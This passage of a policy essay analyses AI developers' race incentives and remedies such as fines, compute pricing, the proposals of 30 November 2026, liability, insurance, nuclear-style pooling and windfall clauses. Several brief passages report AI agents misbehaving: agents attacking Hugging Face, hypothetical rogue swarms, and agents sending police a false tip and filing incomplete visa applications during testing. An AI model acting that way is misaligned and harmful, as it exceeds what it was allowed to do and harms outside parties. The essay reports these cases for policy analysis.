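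*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* gives another reason to doubt that a larger penalty always deters. Raising the maximum risk of a private setback from 60% to 90% did not significantly change how often participants chose unsafe development. They were more likely to choose it after their opponent had, and tended to do so more when they were behind. If developers behave similarly, a law may help mainly by holding their rivals back. However, the analysis of rivals' moves was exploratory, and people may respond differently to a legal penalty than to a chance of losing a game.

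In the two-developer example, a reward for restraint has the same thresholds as a penalty. A payment of 2 makes mutual restraint an equilibrium, and anything above 3 makes restraint dominant. But the government has to pay the reward, and making restraint dominant would cost it more than 6 for the two developers together. A penalty that everyone believes will be applied costs it little beyond enforcement.

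### The price of computing power

Cheaper compute could serve as a reward, but developers can also use it to race. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) studies this problem with a model in which each developer buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. Compute used for performance improves the developer's chance of winning, and compute used for safety reduces the chance of a disaster that would harm every developer.

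Three quantities determine what a change in price does. A 1% increase in safety compute improves safety by α%. A 1% increase in performance compute improves performance by β%. Each 1% improvement in performance then reduces safety by θ%, because more capable systems are harder to make safe. For identical developers, a higher price makes disaster less likely if and only if

θ > α/β.

To see why, suppose α and β are both 0.5 and a developer doubles both kinds of spending. Its odds of avoiding a disaster change by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). If θ is 1.5, the odds fall by about 16%, so a tax on compute would improve safety. If θ is 0.5, the odds rise by about 19%, so the same tax would reduce safety. A government would need to know which case applies, but Jensen and colleagues found far less research on how safety improves with compute than on how performance does.

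Subsidising one developer can make disaster more likely if the subsidy is modest, because it intensifies the race without ending it. A very large subsidy can make disaster as unlikely as the government wants, because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured developer can concentrate on safety. In one case where a developer was twice as productive as its rival and higher performance greatly reduced safety, the safest policy was to subsidise neither.

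Subsidising the more careful developer doesn't reliably improve safety either. It helps if only the winner can cause a disaster and the rival thinks safety is trivially easy. But when the developers differ only a little, it often reduces safety. If one developer is more careful because it expects a disaster to be worse, subsidising the other can even be better. The less careful developer then feels less pressure to sacrifice safety, and the more careful one won't sacrifice much to keep up.

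These results come from numerical tests of selected cases, not proofs, and the model assumes that the prize for winning is fixed. They are still evidence against giving a company an unconditional discount because it is reputed to be responsible. Jensen and colleagues suggest studying contracts that exchange cheaper compute for a promised level of safety. The safety condition is essential in the example, because a discount that both racers and restrainers receive raises every payoff and leaves the gap of 2 unchanged.

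### What existing laws would cost a racer

| Law | Main duties for the largest developers | Maximum fine | Limit on pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union's AI Act | Evaluate the most powerful general-purpose models, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No speed limit, but the European Commission can restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market |
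| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report critical incidents and protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation | Only what the developer's own framework promises |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | None |

None of these laws prohibits or penalizes speed itself. A developer that files every report and follows its own framework can work as fast as it likes. The European law comes closest to a restraint because losing access to the European market could cost a developer far more than the fine. But losing access would mainly affect what the company sells in Europe, and it could keep using the model internally to build the next one.

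Even if every act of racing broke the European law, the Commission caught every racer, and the payoffs consisted entirely of one year's turnover, racing would still be dominant under a 3% fine. The fine would lower the payoff for racing alone from 8 to 7.76 and the payoff for mutual racing from 3 to 2.91. Mutual restraint would become an equilibrium only if the fine reached 25% of turnover, or 50% if the Commission caught only half the racers. No fine below 100% could make restraint dominant, because a developer that restrains alone gets nothing and a racer would always keep something.

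A fine of three per cent of annual turnover is about eleven days' revenue. If a new model would increase a company's sales by a fifth, the fine equals about 55 days of the extra sales. If complying would delay the model for longer than that, the company would do better to release it and pay the fine.

The American fines are much smaller. California's heavier duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A company of that size takes in $1 million, the amount of California's fine, in less than 18 hours, and New York's $3 million in just over two days. Fines for repeated violations could add up, and bad publicity might hurt more, but neither state's penalties come close to the thresholds in the example.

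California's SB 53 makes some voluntary promises enforceable, since a developer can be fined for breaking its own framework. This gives developers a reason to promise little. According to thezvi, Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its main safety policy, which he takes as proof that a company will write one document for the law and another "for real".

### The proposals of 30 November

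Amodei and OpenAI's leaders both proposed stronger rules on 30 November 2026. Amodei's essay outlines five principles for a federal law. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* and Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, give most of the details:

1. Developers would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally, and would report serious incidents.
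2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block releases, training and internal use.
3. Every frontier developer would have to admit embedded evaluators.
4. A much more capable model could not help build its successors for the first 60 to 90 days, except in safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
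5. An agency could block models that passed set levels of capability without matching improvements in safety.

The first three principles mostly provide information, though the second includes a power to block models that would work like a licence. The last two would directly limit the pace of development. Amodei prefers capability thresholds to caps on computing power, but he doesn't propose values for the thresholds, which leaves the most important decision to the agency.

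The waiting period is the most concrete limit, and its effect depends on how useful each new model is for research. Suppose a developer normally builds a new model every 120 days, and each one makes research 30% faster than the last. If researchers must use the old model for the first 75 days, the next model takes about 137 days, or 14% longer. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day rule would add only about 3%. If each new model doubled the speed of research, the 75-day wait would add 31%. These numbers are illustrative, but they show that the rule would cause little delay while AI contributes little to research and more as AI begins to improve itself, which is an attractive feature.

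The exemption for safety work could weaken the regulation. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) points out that outsiders can more easily measure a developer's compute use than tell safety research from capability research, and that legitimate safety research can also make models more capable. Embedded evaluators would have to judge individual projects as well as count chips.

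OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI could surpass human intelligence. The limits could rise over time, and developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI argued that shared standards would let progress continue without putting more cautious companies "at a competitive disadvantage", according to Mint's *People must remain in control of future*. That disadvantage is the same problem as the payoff of 0 for a developer that restrains itself alone.

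OpenAI would base its thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which it calls its closest approximation of a model's IQ (NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026)). A single number would be easier to enforce than a general duty to be careful. But Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that scores are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A developer could therefore build a much more capable system without crossing the threshold. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published scores, because the scores come from its internal code.

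InfoCom adds that OpenAI did not say how the limits would be enforced or what role governments would have. Amodei's plan is stronger here because it names a power that could stop a developer from racing. Such a power matters because rivals cannot count on his own company's measures, which he describes as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

### Prospects in the new Congress

Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, and a spokesperson for Chuck Schumer, their Senate leader, has called AI a top priority. In interviews with Stanton, Steven Cohen of Columbia University said he expects the Trump administration to veto any regulation Congress passes, but Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan said she thinks Republicans have seen the consequences of doing nothing and may cooperate.

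Until Trump's term ends in January 2029, a federal law needs either his approval or a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override his veto. He has dismissed calls for regulation, so a binding limit on the pace of AI development looks unlikely in this Congress unless another serious incident changes his mind or the minds of many Republicans. Disclosure and testing requirements seem more achievable, though they would do less to slow a race.

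Supporters of regulation also disagree about how far to go. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, and some safety experts say Amodei's plan would not stop the most dangerous advances (Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026)). A ban would rule out racing towards such systems, whereas Amodei's plan would let developers continue once they satisfied a regulator. Amodei's plan probably has a better chance of attracting Republican votes, but it will also need votes from people who consider it inadequate.

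### Capture, relocation and weak enforcement

David Sacks bases his charge of regulatory capture on the cost of compliance. He argues that testing and paperwork are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", particularly a laboratory with a single family of models, and that such rules don't suit the many small custom models that businesses use (VandeHei and Allen). Amodei's plan addresses this objection by covering only frontier companies. VandeHei and Allen note that small models can be dangerous too, especially if anyone can download and modify them. That is a good argument for regulating their misuse, but the developers racing at the frontier are few and large, so a law aimed at the race can reasonably exempt everyone else.

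Even with the exemption, a large company could still write rules that hurt its nearest competitors. Mandatory testing and embedded evaluators fit Sacks's description, since they cost a smaller frontier developer a larger share of its revenue. The waiting period does not, because the leader would lose most from it. In the illustration above, a developer whose new model doubled the speed of research would lose 31%, while one whose model raised it by 30% would lose 14%. Capability thresholds could hold back the leader if it reached them first, or protect it if the agency set them just above what the leader had already built.

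Regulatory capture might even slow the race by reducing the number of developers. In Gan's model, two developers face a 53% chance of catastrophe, three face 75%, and four or five face 81%, because each additional rival makes the others race harder. But having fewer developers would also raise prices and concentrate power, and a government could slow the race without choosing the winners.

Another objection is that developers would move abroad. Jensen and colleagues warn that governments may regulate too little because they want to outcompete one another. A developer gets a payoff of 6 if it stays and both developers comply, and 8 − M if it leaves and races alone, where M is the payoff it loses by moving. It therefore gains by leaving only if M is below 2. A country with the most important customers, data centres and skilled staff can make M large, and it can apply its rules to every model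 sold there, wherever the developer trained it. But a sales rule would not stop a developer from training a model abroad and using it only for research. Amodei would combine domestic rules with controls on chip exports and on China's remote access to data centres, but these controls address foreign competitors more than American companies that leave.

Weak enforcement is the most serious of these objections because it already exists in a mild form. Existing fines are too small to deter a race, and much of the evidence belongs to the companies. Thezvi doubts that anyone could write a risk-report requirement that xAI or Meta would find hard to game, and he has the same doubt about Anthropic, OpenAI and Google if they chose to try. Larger fines would help, but like a large deposit, they may not deter a developer that expects a decisive victory.

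A penalty measured in time would be harder to ignore. In the earlier illustration, skipping the 75-day wait gains a developer about 17 days if its new model makes research 30% faster, and about 38 days if the model doubles the speed. If evaluators discover half of all such breaches, the agency can ensure that cheating loses a developer time on average by stopping its research for more than about 35 days in the first case, or 75 in the second. A delay of any given length also hurts a developer more when more is at stake. Han and colleagues found that slowing an unsafe developer works where taking its earnings does not. But the agency would have to discover the breach before the race was over, and the government would have to be willing to halt research at one of the country's most valuable companies for weeks or months.

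## Liability and insurance

Liability lets developers decide how fast to move and lets people sue them if their systems cause harm, whereas a regulator has to decide in advance how fast is too fast. A developer that expects to pay for the harm it causes should treat other people's losses as its own. Shared fear of a disaster does not give it that incentive. The Trump administration prefers liability to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is to make creators "liable for what they build and generate", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*.

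### When the harm is larger than the company

Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that a developer that races has a 1% chance of causing 10,000 in harm to outsiders, and one that restrains itself causes none. The expected harm from racing is then 100. A developer that had to pay for all of it would get 8 − 100 = −92 for racing alone, so restraint would be dominant by a wide margin.

If the developer has assets of only 100, a disaster bankrupts it and leaves 9,900 of the harm unpaid. Its expected loss is then 1% of 100, or 1, which is below the threshold of 2, so it still races. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in a 1986 paper as the judgment-proof problem, in which people who cannot pay for all the harm they might do have too little reason to avoid it.

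| Assets the developer can lose | Expected liability | Racing while the other restrains | Racing while the other races | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 7 | 2 | Racing is dominant |
| 250 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 0.5 | Two equilibria |
| 400 | 4 | 4 | −1 | Restraint is dominant |
| 10,000 or more | 100 | −92 | −97 | Restraint is dominant |

Once the damages would bankrupt a company, it has no financial reason to care how much worse the harm gets, so the first three rows would be the same if the harm were a hundred times larger. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* makes this point about a system that kills a million people.

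In the table, restraint becomes dominant once the developer's assets are a little above 300, or 3% of the harm, so the developer doesn't have to be able to pay for the whole disaster. But this threshold depends heavily on the chance of disaster. If the developer believes that chance is 0.1%, it needs more than 3,000 at stake. Frontier developers are very valuable, but much of their value comes from investors' hope of future profits, which could vanish in the disaster that produced the claims.

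### Negligence and strict liability

Under negligence, a victim must prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm, whereas under strict liability the developer pays even if it was careful. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, law professor Gabriel Weil explains that the difference matters for AI because a victim suing for negligence must name a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, and under current American law, declining to build or release the system does not count as one.

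Negligence liability therefore makes a developer race more carefully but has little effect on whether it races. Suppose standard safety tests cost 0.1 and halve the chance of disaster to 0.5%. A developer that runs them has taken reasonable care, so it owes nothing for the remaining expected harm of 50 and gets 7.9 for racing alone. Strict liability would make it liable for that harm too, but with assets of 100 it would expect to pay only 0.5.

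American courts already apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite. Weil thinks they could treat the training and release of unpredictable AI systems the same way, or a state legislature could require them to. He prefers legislation because courts can't announce a policy until a case reaches them, whereas a statute could make the liability clear before the first serious accident, so that developers can respond to it.

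### Ways to put more at stake

Legislators could require every frontier developer to hold a minimum amount of assets. In the example, the minimum would have to be 200 to make mutual restraint an equilibrium and more than 300 to make it dominant. An escrowed deposit of only 2.5 made mutual restraint an equilibrium, because evaluators caught 80% of breaches, whereas only 1% of breaches lead to a disaster. Collecting money only after harm occurs is therefore a very expensive way to deter a race. A high minimum would also exclude smaller developers. A large company could evade it by moving its riskiest work into a subsidiary with few assets, unless the law made the parent pay.

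Weil's own proposal is to collect the money earlier through punitive damages, which a court adds to the victim's compensation. A company that caused a small accident, with damages it could afford, would also pay for having risked an uninsurable catastrophe through the same conduct. The companion post, *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, says the aim is for developers to expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause.

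Suppose racing also brings a 10% chance of a small accident that does harm worth 1. Compensation for it adds only 0.1 to the developer's expected liability, bringing it to 1.1. Punitive damages of 20 for each small accident would raise the total to 3.1 and make restraint the dominant strategy. To cover the whole expected catastrophe, the award would have to be 100/0.1 = 1,000, ten times what the developer owns, but as with the minimum assets, a much smaller sum is enough to end the race.

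The proposal depends on small accidents being common. If their chance were 0.5%, the developer's expected liability would be only about 1.5, even if a court took everything it owned after each one. Weil concedes that his scheme would work poorly if developers expected few warning shots, and that a developer might eliminate the warning shots without doing much to prevent the catastrophe. For example, it could block its agents from the websites where they keep causing trouble but leave their underlying behaviour unchanged. He would therefore base the award on how far the precautions that prevent the small harm also reduce the risk of the large one. That is sensible, but somebody would have to estimate this reduction in court.

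Existing law is a further obstacle. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on harm that did not happen. The Supreme Court also said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages would satisfy the Constitution, and the award in the example is twenty times.

Compulsory insurance would put an insurer's money at risk as well as the developer's. Weil suggests requiring coverage that increases with a system's dangerous capabilities. A developer would then have to persuade an insurer to sell it an affordable policy before training or releasing a model. This would help even if the developer's managers underestimated the danger.

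Suppose the law requires cover of 300 and the insurer charges its expected payout. A racing developer pays a premium of 3 and expects to lose 1 from its own assets of 100, so racing costs it 4. A restrained developer pays nothing, and restraint is dominant. But if the insurer cannot tell racing developers from restrained ones and charges both 1.5, racing costs only 1 more than restraint and both race. Insurance therefore needs verification as much as a contract does. It also needs liability. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, criticised a California panel for suggesting that insurance alone would make companies bear the costs of their risks. A company that owes nothing for a disaster has little reason to insure against one, and its insurer would have nothing to pay.

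The last fix is to pool liability, so that rivals pay for one another's accidents. If A causes the disaster, B loses its 100 too. This gets more money to the victims and gives B a reason to find out what A is doing and stop it. It does not deter A directly, because A's own expected loss from racing is still 1. The difficulty is whether B can monitor and stop A, which the American nuclear industry has tried to do among its own companies.

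### How nuclear operators share the bill

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because utilities would not build reactors if a single accident could ruin them. It added the pool in 1975. The scheme now works in steps:

1. Each operator buys the largest private policy available, which has covered $500 million per site since 2024.
2. If an accident does more damage than that, every operator in the country pays a share, up to about $158 million per reactor plus a 5% surcharge, in yearly instalments. With roughly 95 reactors, this brings the total to about $16 billion.
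3. In a sufficiently serious accident, operators give up most of their legal defences, so victims do not have to prove negligence.
4. Beyond the total, the industry owes nothing more, and Congress decides whether to provide further compensation.

An owner's share of the pool does not depend on fault. The owner of a single reactor would pay about 1% of the pooled money after its own accident and the same after another owner's. Its main reason to be careful is that it would lose its reactor in an accident. The clean-up at Three Mile Island cost about $1 billion, whereas insurers paid roughly $71 million in claims and legal costs. Nobody has ever had to draw on the pool.

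The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island also shows that the liability pool did not create effective mutual policing by itself, since the pool had already existed for four years. The industry founded its inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, only after the accident. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees describes how its inspectors grade each plant and present the results to the companies' chief executives in front of their peers. The industry's mutual insurer, which covers damage to the plants themselves, takes the grades into account, so a bad grade can cost a company money as well as embarrass its chief executive.

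Even that was not always enough. Rees recounts that the institute criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. The company changed its leadership only after the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant in 1987 because operators had been found sleeping on duty.

Safety improved, with unplanned automatic shutdowns, a common sign of trouble, falling from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two by the early 1990s. But the government tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island and operators gained experience, which could also explain the improvement. Studies of the chemical industry's scheme could compare members with non-members, but every nuclear operator joined the institute. The evidence fits the view that peer inspection helped when backed by a regulator, but it shows very little about what the pooled liability contributed.

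AI developers would find peer inspection harder to copy because they compete directly, while most utilities in the 1980s had local monopolies. A neutral inspector could reduce that problem, and with only a handful of members, each developer would have much more at stake in a rival's accident than a utility has in another utility's. The liability cap is a bad feature to copy because it limits what the industry pays for the catastrophes that make AI different from ordinary products.

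### What insurers will cover

The insurance market is far from able to fund such a pool. Most AI policies on sale are for businesses that use AI. The reinsurer Munich Re has offered cover since 2018 for systems that perform worse than promised, and in 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began selling policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for legal claims and losses when an AI product fails. These policies are useful to a company whose chatbot gives a customer wrong information, but they were not designed to cover a swarm of agents that takes over the internet.

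Ordinary business policies have become narrower. Verisk, which writes standard forms for American insurers, introduced optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies, effective January 2026. An insurer that adopts the broadest exclusion does not pay for injury or damage arising from generative AI.

Developers have some insurance of their own. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had secured up to $300 million in coverage for emerging AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources put the figure much lower. If a rogue swarm did $100 billion of damage, the low end of what Amodei fears, $300 million would pay for 0.3% of it.

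Insurers struggle with AI for the same reasons courts do. Douglas, in *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, points to foreseeability and causation, since models can fail in ways that are unexpected and hard to explain. Insurers price policies from past claims, and there are none for a catastrophe that has never happened, so they may refuse to sell cover. If the law required cover, that refusal would in effect ban frontier development just because insurers could not calculate the risk. If there is to be such a ban, a legislature should decide on it openly.

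### The law at the end of 2026

Existing American law is poorly suited to AI agents. Stanciuc reports that the main federal hacking law requires proving intent, which is hard when an agent acts on its own, and that it is unclear whether to blame the company that built the model or the one that used it. Stanciuc also relays Weil's warning that nobody might be legally responsible when an agent does something that would be a crime if a person did it. Weil was still calling for changes at the end of October, in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026).

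Two proposals in Congress would fill the gap. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers civilly and criminally liable if they knew or should have known that an agent could hack and failed to add reasonable safeguards. Companies that knowingly run an agent would be liable if it recklessly caused damage (MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*). The threat of prison, which Murphy emphasised, could deter executives whose company is too poor to pay for the harm. But a developer with reasonable safeguards would avoid this liability and could race as before. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue, as Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. It would hold developers responsible even if they had taken reasonable care, so it would do more to discourage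 racing, but only up to the amount developers can pay.

California has moved in smaller steps. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have created liability only for mass casualties or damage above $500 million (Stein and Harris, *California Governor's Report Sidesteps AI Liability*, 2025). A year later he signed AB 316, which stops developers from arguing in their defense that the AI acted autonomously (Random Lengths News, *Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Bills to Protect Children Online From AI*, 2025). Victims must still prove the other elements of their case.

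Some earlier drafts of California's SB 813, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2026, limited AI developers' liability. The March 2025 version gave civil immunity for harm caused by any AI system that an approved private body had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025). A later draft replaced the immunity with a presumption, which victims could try to rebut, that the developer had taken reasonable care. The enacted law has neither protection and does not require audits. It provides only that an audit under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit (CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026)). A law firm's analysis, Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026), describes the audit clause as unclear but says courts may count an audit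 in the developer's favour.

The dropped liability shield would have made racing more attractive. If a certificate cost 0.3 and removed an expected liability of 1, the payoff for racing alone would rise from 7 to 7.7. A shield can support restraint only if developers must show restraint to earn it, and certifiers competing for developers' business would be tempted to require less restraint.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI liability directive that would have let courts order developers to disclose evidence and, in some cases, presume that a developer's fault had caused the harm. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. The EU did adopt a revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for defects without proof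 of fault. However, only individuals can claim under it, for losses such as injury, damaged property or destroyed data, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not.

Jay Clayton, head of the White House's Super Intelligence Force, spoke as if the law were already settled when he said of AI that hacks websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible" (MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026)). Yet the Force's task includes considering whether and how existing liability laws can be used against AI companies, as Baker Botts note, and its recommendations are not due until around the start of February 2027. The Justice Department announced its own task force in November to coordinate civil and criminal cases involving AI (National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026)), but neither body can create liability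 that Congress and the courts have not.

Scott Kupor, the Force's vice chair, counts existing product-liability law as part of its framework but warns against broadly slowing AI development, because other countries would continue (MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*). These positions are difficult to combine, because developers would slow down if liability made them pay for the risks of racing. An administration that expects liability to leave the pace unchanged must think either that the risks are small or that developers will pay little for them.

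The Federal Trade Commission's investigation could produce evidence sooner than a lawsuit, since Baker Botts expects it to compel testimony from executives and the release of documents. It is a weaker source of penalties, because the commission generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. The commission must first obtain an order and can then fine the company for violating that order, which might not happen until long after a race was over.

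### Liability alongside regulation

Courts can't award damages if a disaster destroys them, and even if they survive, their judgment may come too late. If there is a 10% chance each month that someone permanently wins the race, the chance that it is still undecided after a three-year lawsuit is about 2%. By then, the winner might be rich enough to pay the damages easily or powerful enough to refuse.

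Cause is easier to prove in some cases than in others. Investigators could trace the attack on Hugging Face to OpenAI's agents because the agents left records. If a terrorist used several models, a textbook and a private laboratory to make a weapon, investigators would find it much harder to show which developer's help had mattered. Liability will therefore do more to prevent accidents by a developer's own agents than misuse by its customers.

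Ordinary compensation also would not deter minor incidents that may be signs of something worse. In 2026, for example, Anthropic's agents sent a false tip to the police and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications during testing. Compensation for these acts would be close to zero. This is the best practical argument for Weil's punitive damages, but setting them would involve a lot of guesswork, because a judge would have to estimate how much catastrophic risk an incomplete visa application represents.

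Shavell (1984) found that liability works better when companies know more about the risks than officials do, but regulation works better when companies could not pay for the harm or would probably escape a lawsuit. Frontier AI has all three features, which makes it hard to choose between them. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, rejects the view of van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung that liability should mostly fill gaps until regulation arrives. He argues that liability directly addresses the central problem, which is that developers impose risks on others without paying for them. This is true for harm that developers can pay for. For harm beyond their means, his scheme requires either frequent warning shots or an insurer that can refuse coverage, and relying on such an insurer is close to a private licensing system.

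Liability and regulation can each make up for the other's weaknesses. A safety standard gives courts a measure of reasonable care, while liability gives developers a reason to exceed the standard when they know of a danger that officials have missed. Audits and incident reports can supply the proof that victims lack, but a developer that expects its reports to be used against it in court will report as little as it can. If Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a story on a software vendor's website, is right, the Super Intelligence Force has urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents. That would be reasonable if the limit covered only the penalty for the reported incident and left victims free to sue. Broader immunity would give officials more information about the race but remove one of the few deterrents to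 joining it.

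## Sharing the gains from AI

Sharing the gains from AI weakens the motive to race by taking some of the winner's gains, much as a fine or a damages award takes money from a racer. Sharing can also give the proceeds to the loser, so a developer that holds back has less to fear from losing.

How much there is to share depends on how much being first is worth. Askell and colleagues list the usual advantages. A leader can patent its methods or keep them secret, retain customers who find switching expensive, and secure scarce hardware and staff before its rivals do. When these advantages are large, a developer that spends a month on safety testing loses more from the delay than it spends on the tests. Askell and colleagues add that companies which arrive later can copy the leader's research, and sometimes benefit from having waited. Politicians tend to talk as if the winner takes everything.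 "Whoever wins AI, wins," Donald Trump said, as quoted in The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* The column describes a model of a two-player race in which a larger advantage for the winner leaves less room for an agreement that both sides would rationally accept.

### Paying the rival or paying the public

Suppose each developer in the two-developer example gives the other a share s of its payoff. As before, the numbers are illustrative, not estimates. If both make the same choice, the payments cancel out and each still gets 6 or 3. If A races alone, it keeps 8(1 − s) and B receives 8s. Mutual restraint is an equilibrium if

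8(1 − s) ≤ 6, which is the same as s ≥ 25%,

and restraint is dominant if

8s > 3, which is the same as s > 37.5%.

If a developer that races alone pays the same share to the public, its prize shrinks by the same amount, so mutual restraint again becomes an equilibrium at a share of 25%. But the developer that held back still gets 0, so racing remains the best response to a rival that races, however large the share is.

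| Share the lone racer gives up | What it keeps | Confidence A needs in B's restraint if the rival is paid | Confidence A needs if the public is paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.2 | Racing is dominant | Racing is dominant |
| 30% | 5.6 | 60% | 88% |
| 40% | 4.8 | None, because restraint is dominant | 71% |
| 50% | 4 | None, because restraint is dominant | 60% |

An ordinary profit tax does less than either. It takes the same percentage of the payoffs of 8, 6 and 3, so racing stays dominant at any tax rate below 100%.

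Payments between rivals don't always prevent a race. If two developers split everything equally, each cares only about their joint total. That total is 12 if both restrain themselves, 8 if one races and 6 if both race, so they prefer mutual restraint. But if a decisive lead raised the payoff for racing alone to 13, the pair would gain more from having one racer than from mutual restraint, and they would agree to let one of them race. Sharing with a rival also gives neither developer a reason to care about harm to anyone else.

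### How developers could share with one another

Developers could own shares in each other, pay part of their profits into a pool, promise to join whichever of them is closest to success, or build the most powerful systems in a joint project. A joint project would limit racing the most, since the partners could not race each other, though they could still race outsiders. Felstead describes more limited collaboration, in which developers pool computing power for safety work or build models together for testing. He expects this to give each developer a stake in the others' commitment to safety. But it would only share the cost of safety, without changing the prize for winning.

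Microsoft, itself an AI developer, already owned about 27% of OpenAI in early 2026, according to The Fletcher School's *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders* (2026). The example shows why it would matter if OpenAI owned none of Microsoft in return. Suppose B owns 27% of A, and A owns none of B. If both restrain, B gets its own 6 plus 1.62 from A, or 7.62, so racing alone for 8 gains it only 0.38, compared with 2 without the stake. A's other shareholders get 73% of whatever A earns, so they still do better if A races alone for 8 than if both restrain and A earns 6. A one-way stake therefore reduces the owner's incentive to race, but not that of the company it partly owns.

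### The windfall clause

The best-known plan for sharing the gains with the public is the windfall clause, a promise made in advance to give away part of any extreme profits from AI. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) defines these as profits that a company could not earn without a breakthrough that transforms the economy. It ties the payments to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, and raises the rate in steps, as an income tax does.

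| Part of the profit, as a share of gross world product | Rate |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Their example is a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). It would owe:

1. nothing on the first $268 billion;
2. 1% of the next $2,412 billion, or $24.12 billion;
3. 20% of the remaining $2,320 billion, or $464 billion.

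The total is $488.12 billion, a little under 10% of the profit. On this schedule, a company would give away a quarter of its profit only once that profit reached about 13% of gross world product.

O'Keefe and colleagues designed the clause to spread wealth and cushion job losses. Two of their design rules make it less useful for ending a race, because they keep winning attractive. The rules are that signatories should always gain by earning more and should remain able to compete with companies that did not sign.

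They argue that companies can afford to sign while their chance of enormous profits is small, because the expected cost is low. For a company with a 1% chance of such profits, they put that cost at about $650 million in present value, some 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. By the same reasoning, signing becomes more expensive if companies wait until their chances improve. A company with a 10% chance would face ten times that cost, and investors now value the leading developers as if enormous profits were a serious possibility.

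O'Keefe and colleagues concede that taxation might be better overall. But a clause needs only companies' consent, and the money it raises can cross borders. *Democratising AI* (2023) treats the clause as a middle way, on the ground that taxes may not be enough if a few laboratories collect monopoly profits.

### When a windfall clause makes a race safer

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) assumes that developers put some value on the causes their donations support, so a developer that loses the race still gets something it wants. If developers placed no value on the public's gain, a clause that took the same share of every prize would slow them no more than a profit tax would.

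This analysis builds on an earlier model of a race with one winner. Each developer chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. Safety slows it down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. A disaster leaves everybody with nothing. The other important number, e, measures how bad a rival's victory is compared with a disaster, so at e = 0.5 a rival's victory is half as bad.

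Suppose the developers know one another's capabilities. The runner-up will cut its safety until a risky victory is worth no more to it than a safer defeat, and the leader must stay ahead of that. If d is the leader's advantage in capability, it can afford a safety level of

d/e, up to a maximum of 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and e at 0.5, the leader wins and has a 40% chance of avoiding disaster. The results below follow from the model's formulas when a clause is added, assuming developers value donated money 60% as much as money they keep.

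| Share of the prize donated | Chance of avoiding disaster | Leader's expected payoff | Runner-up's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
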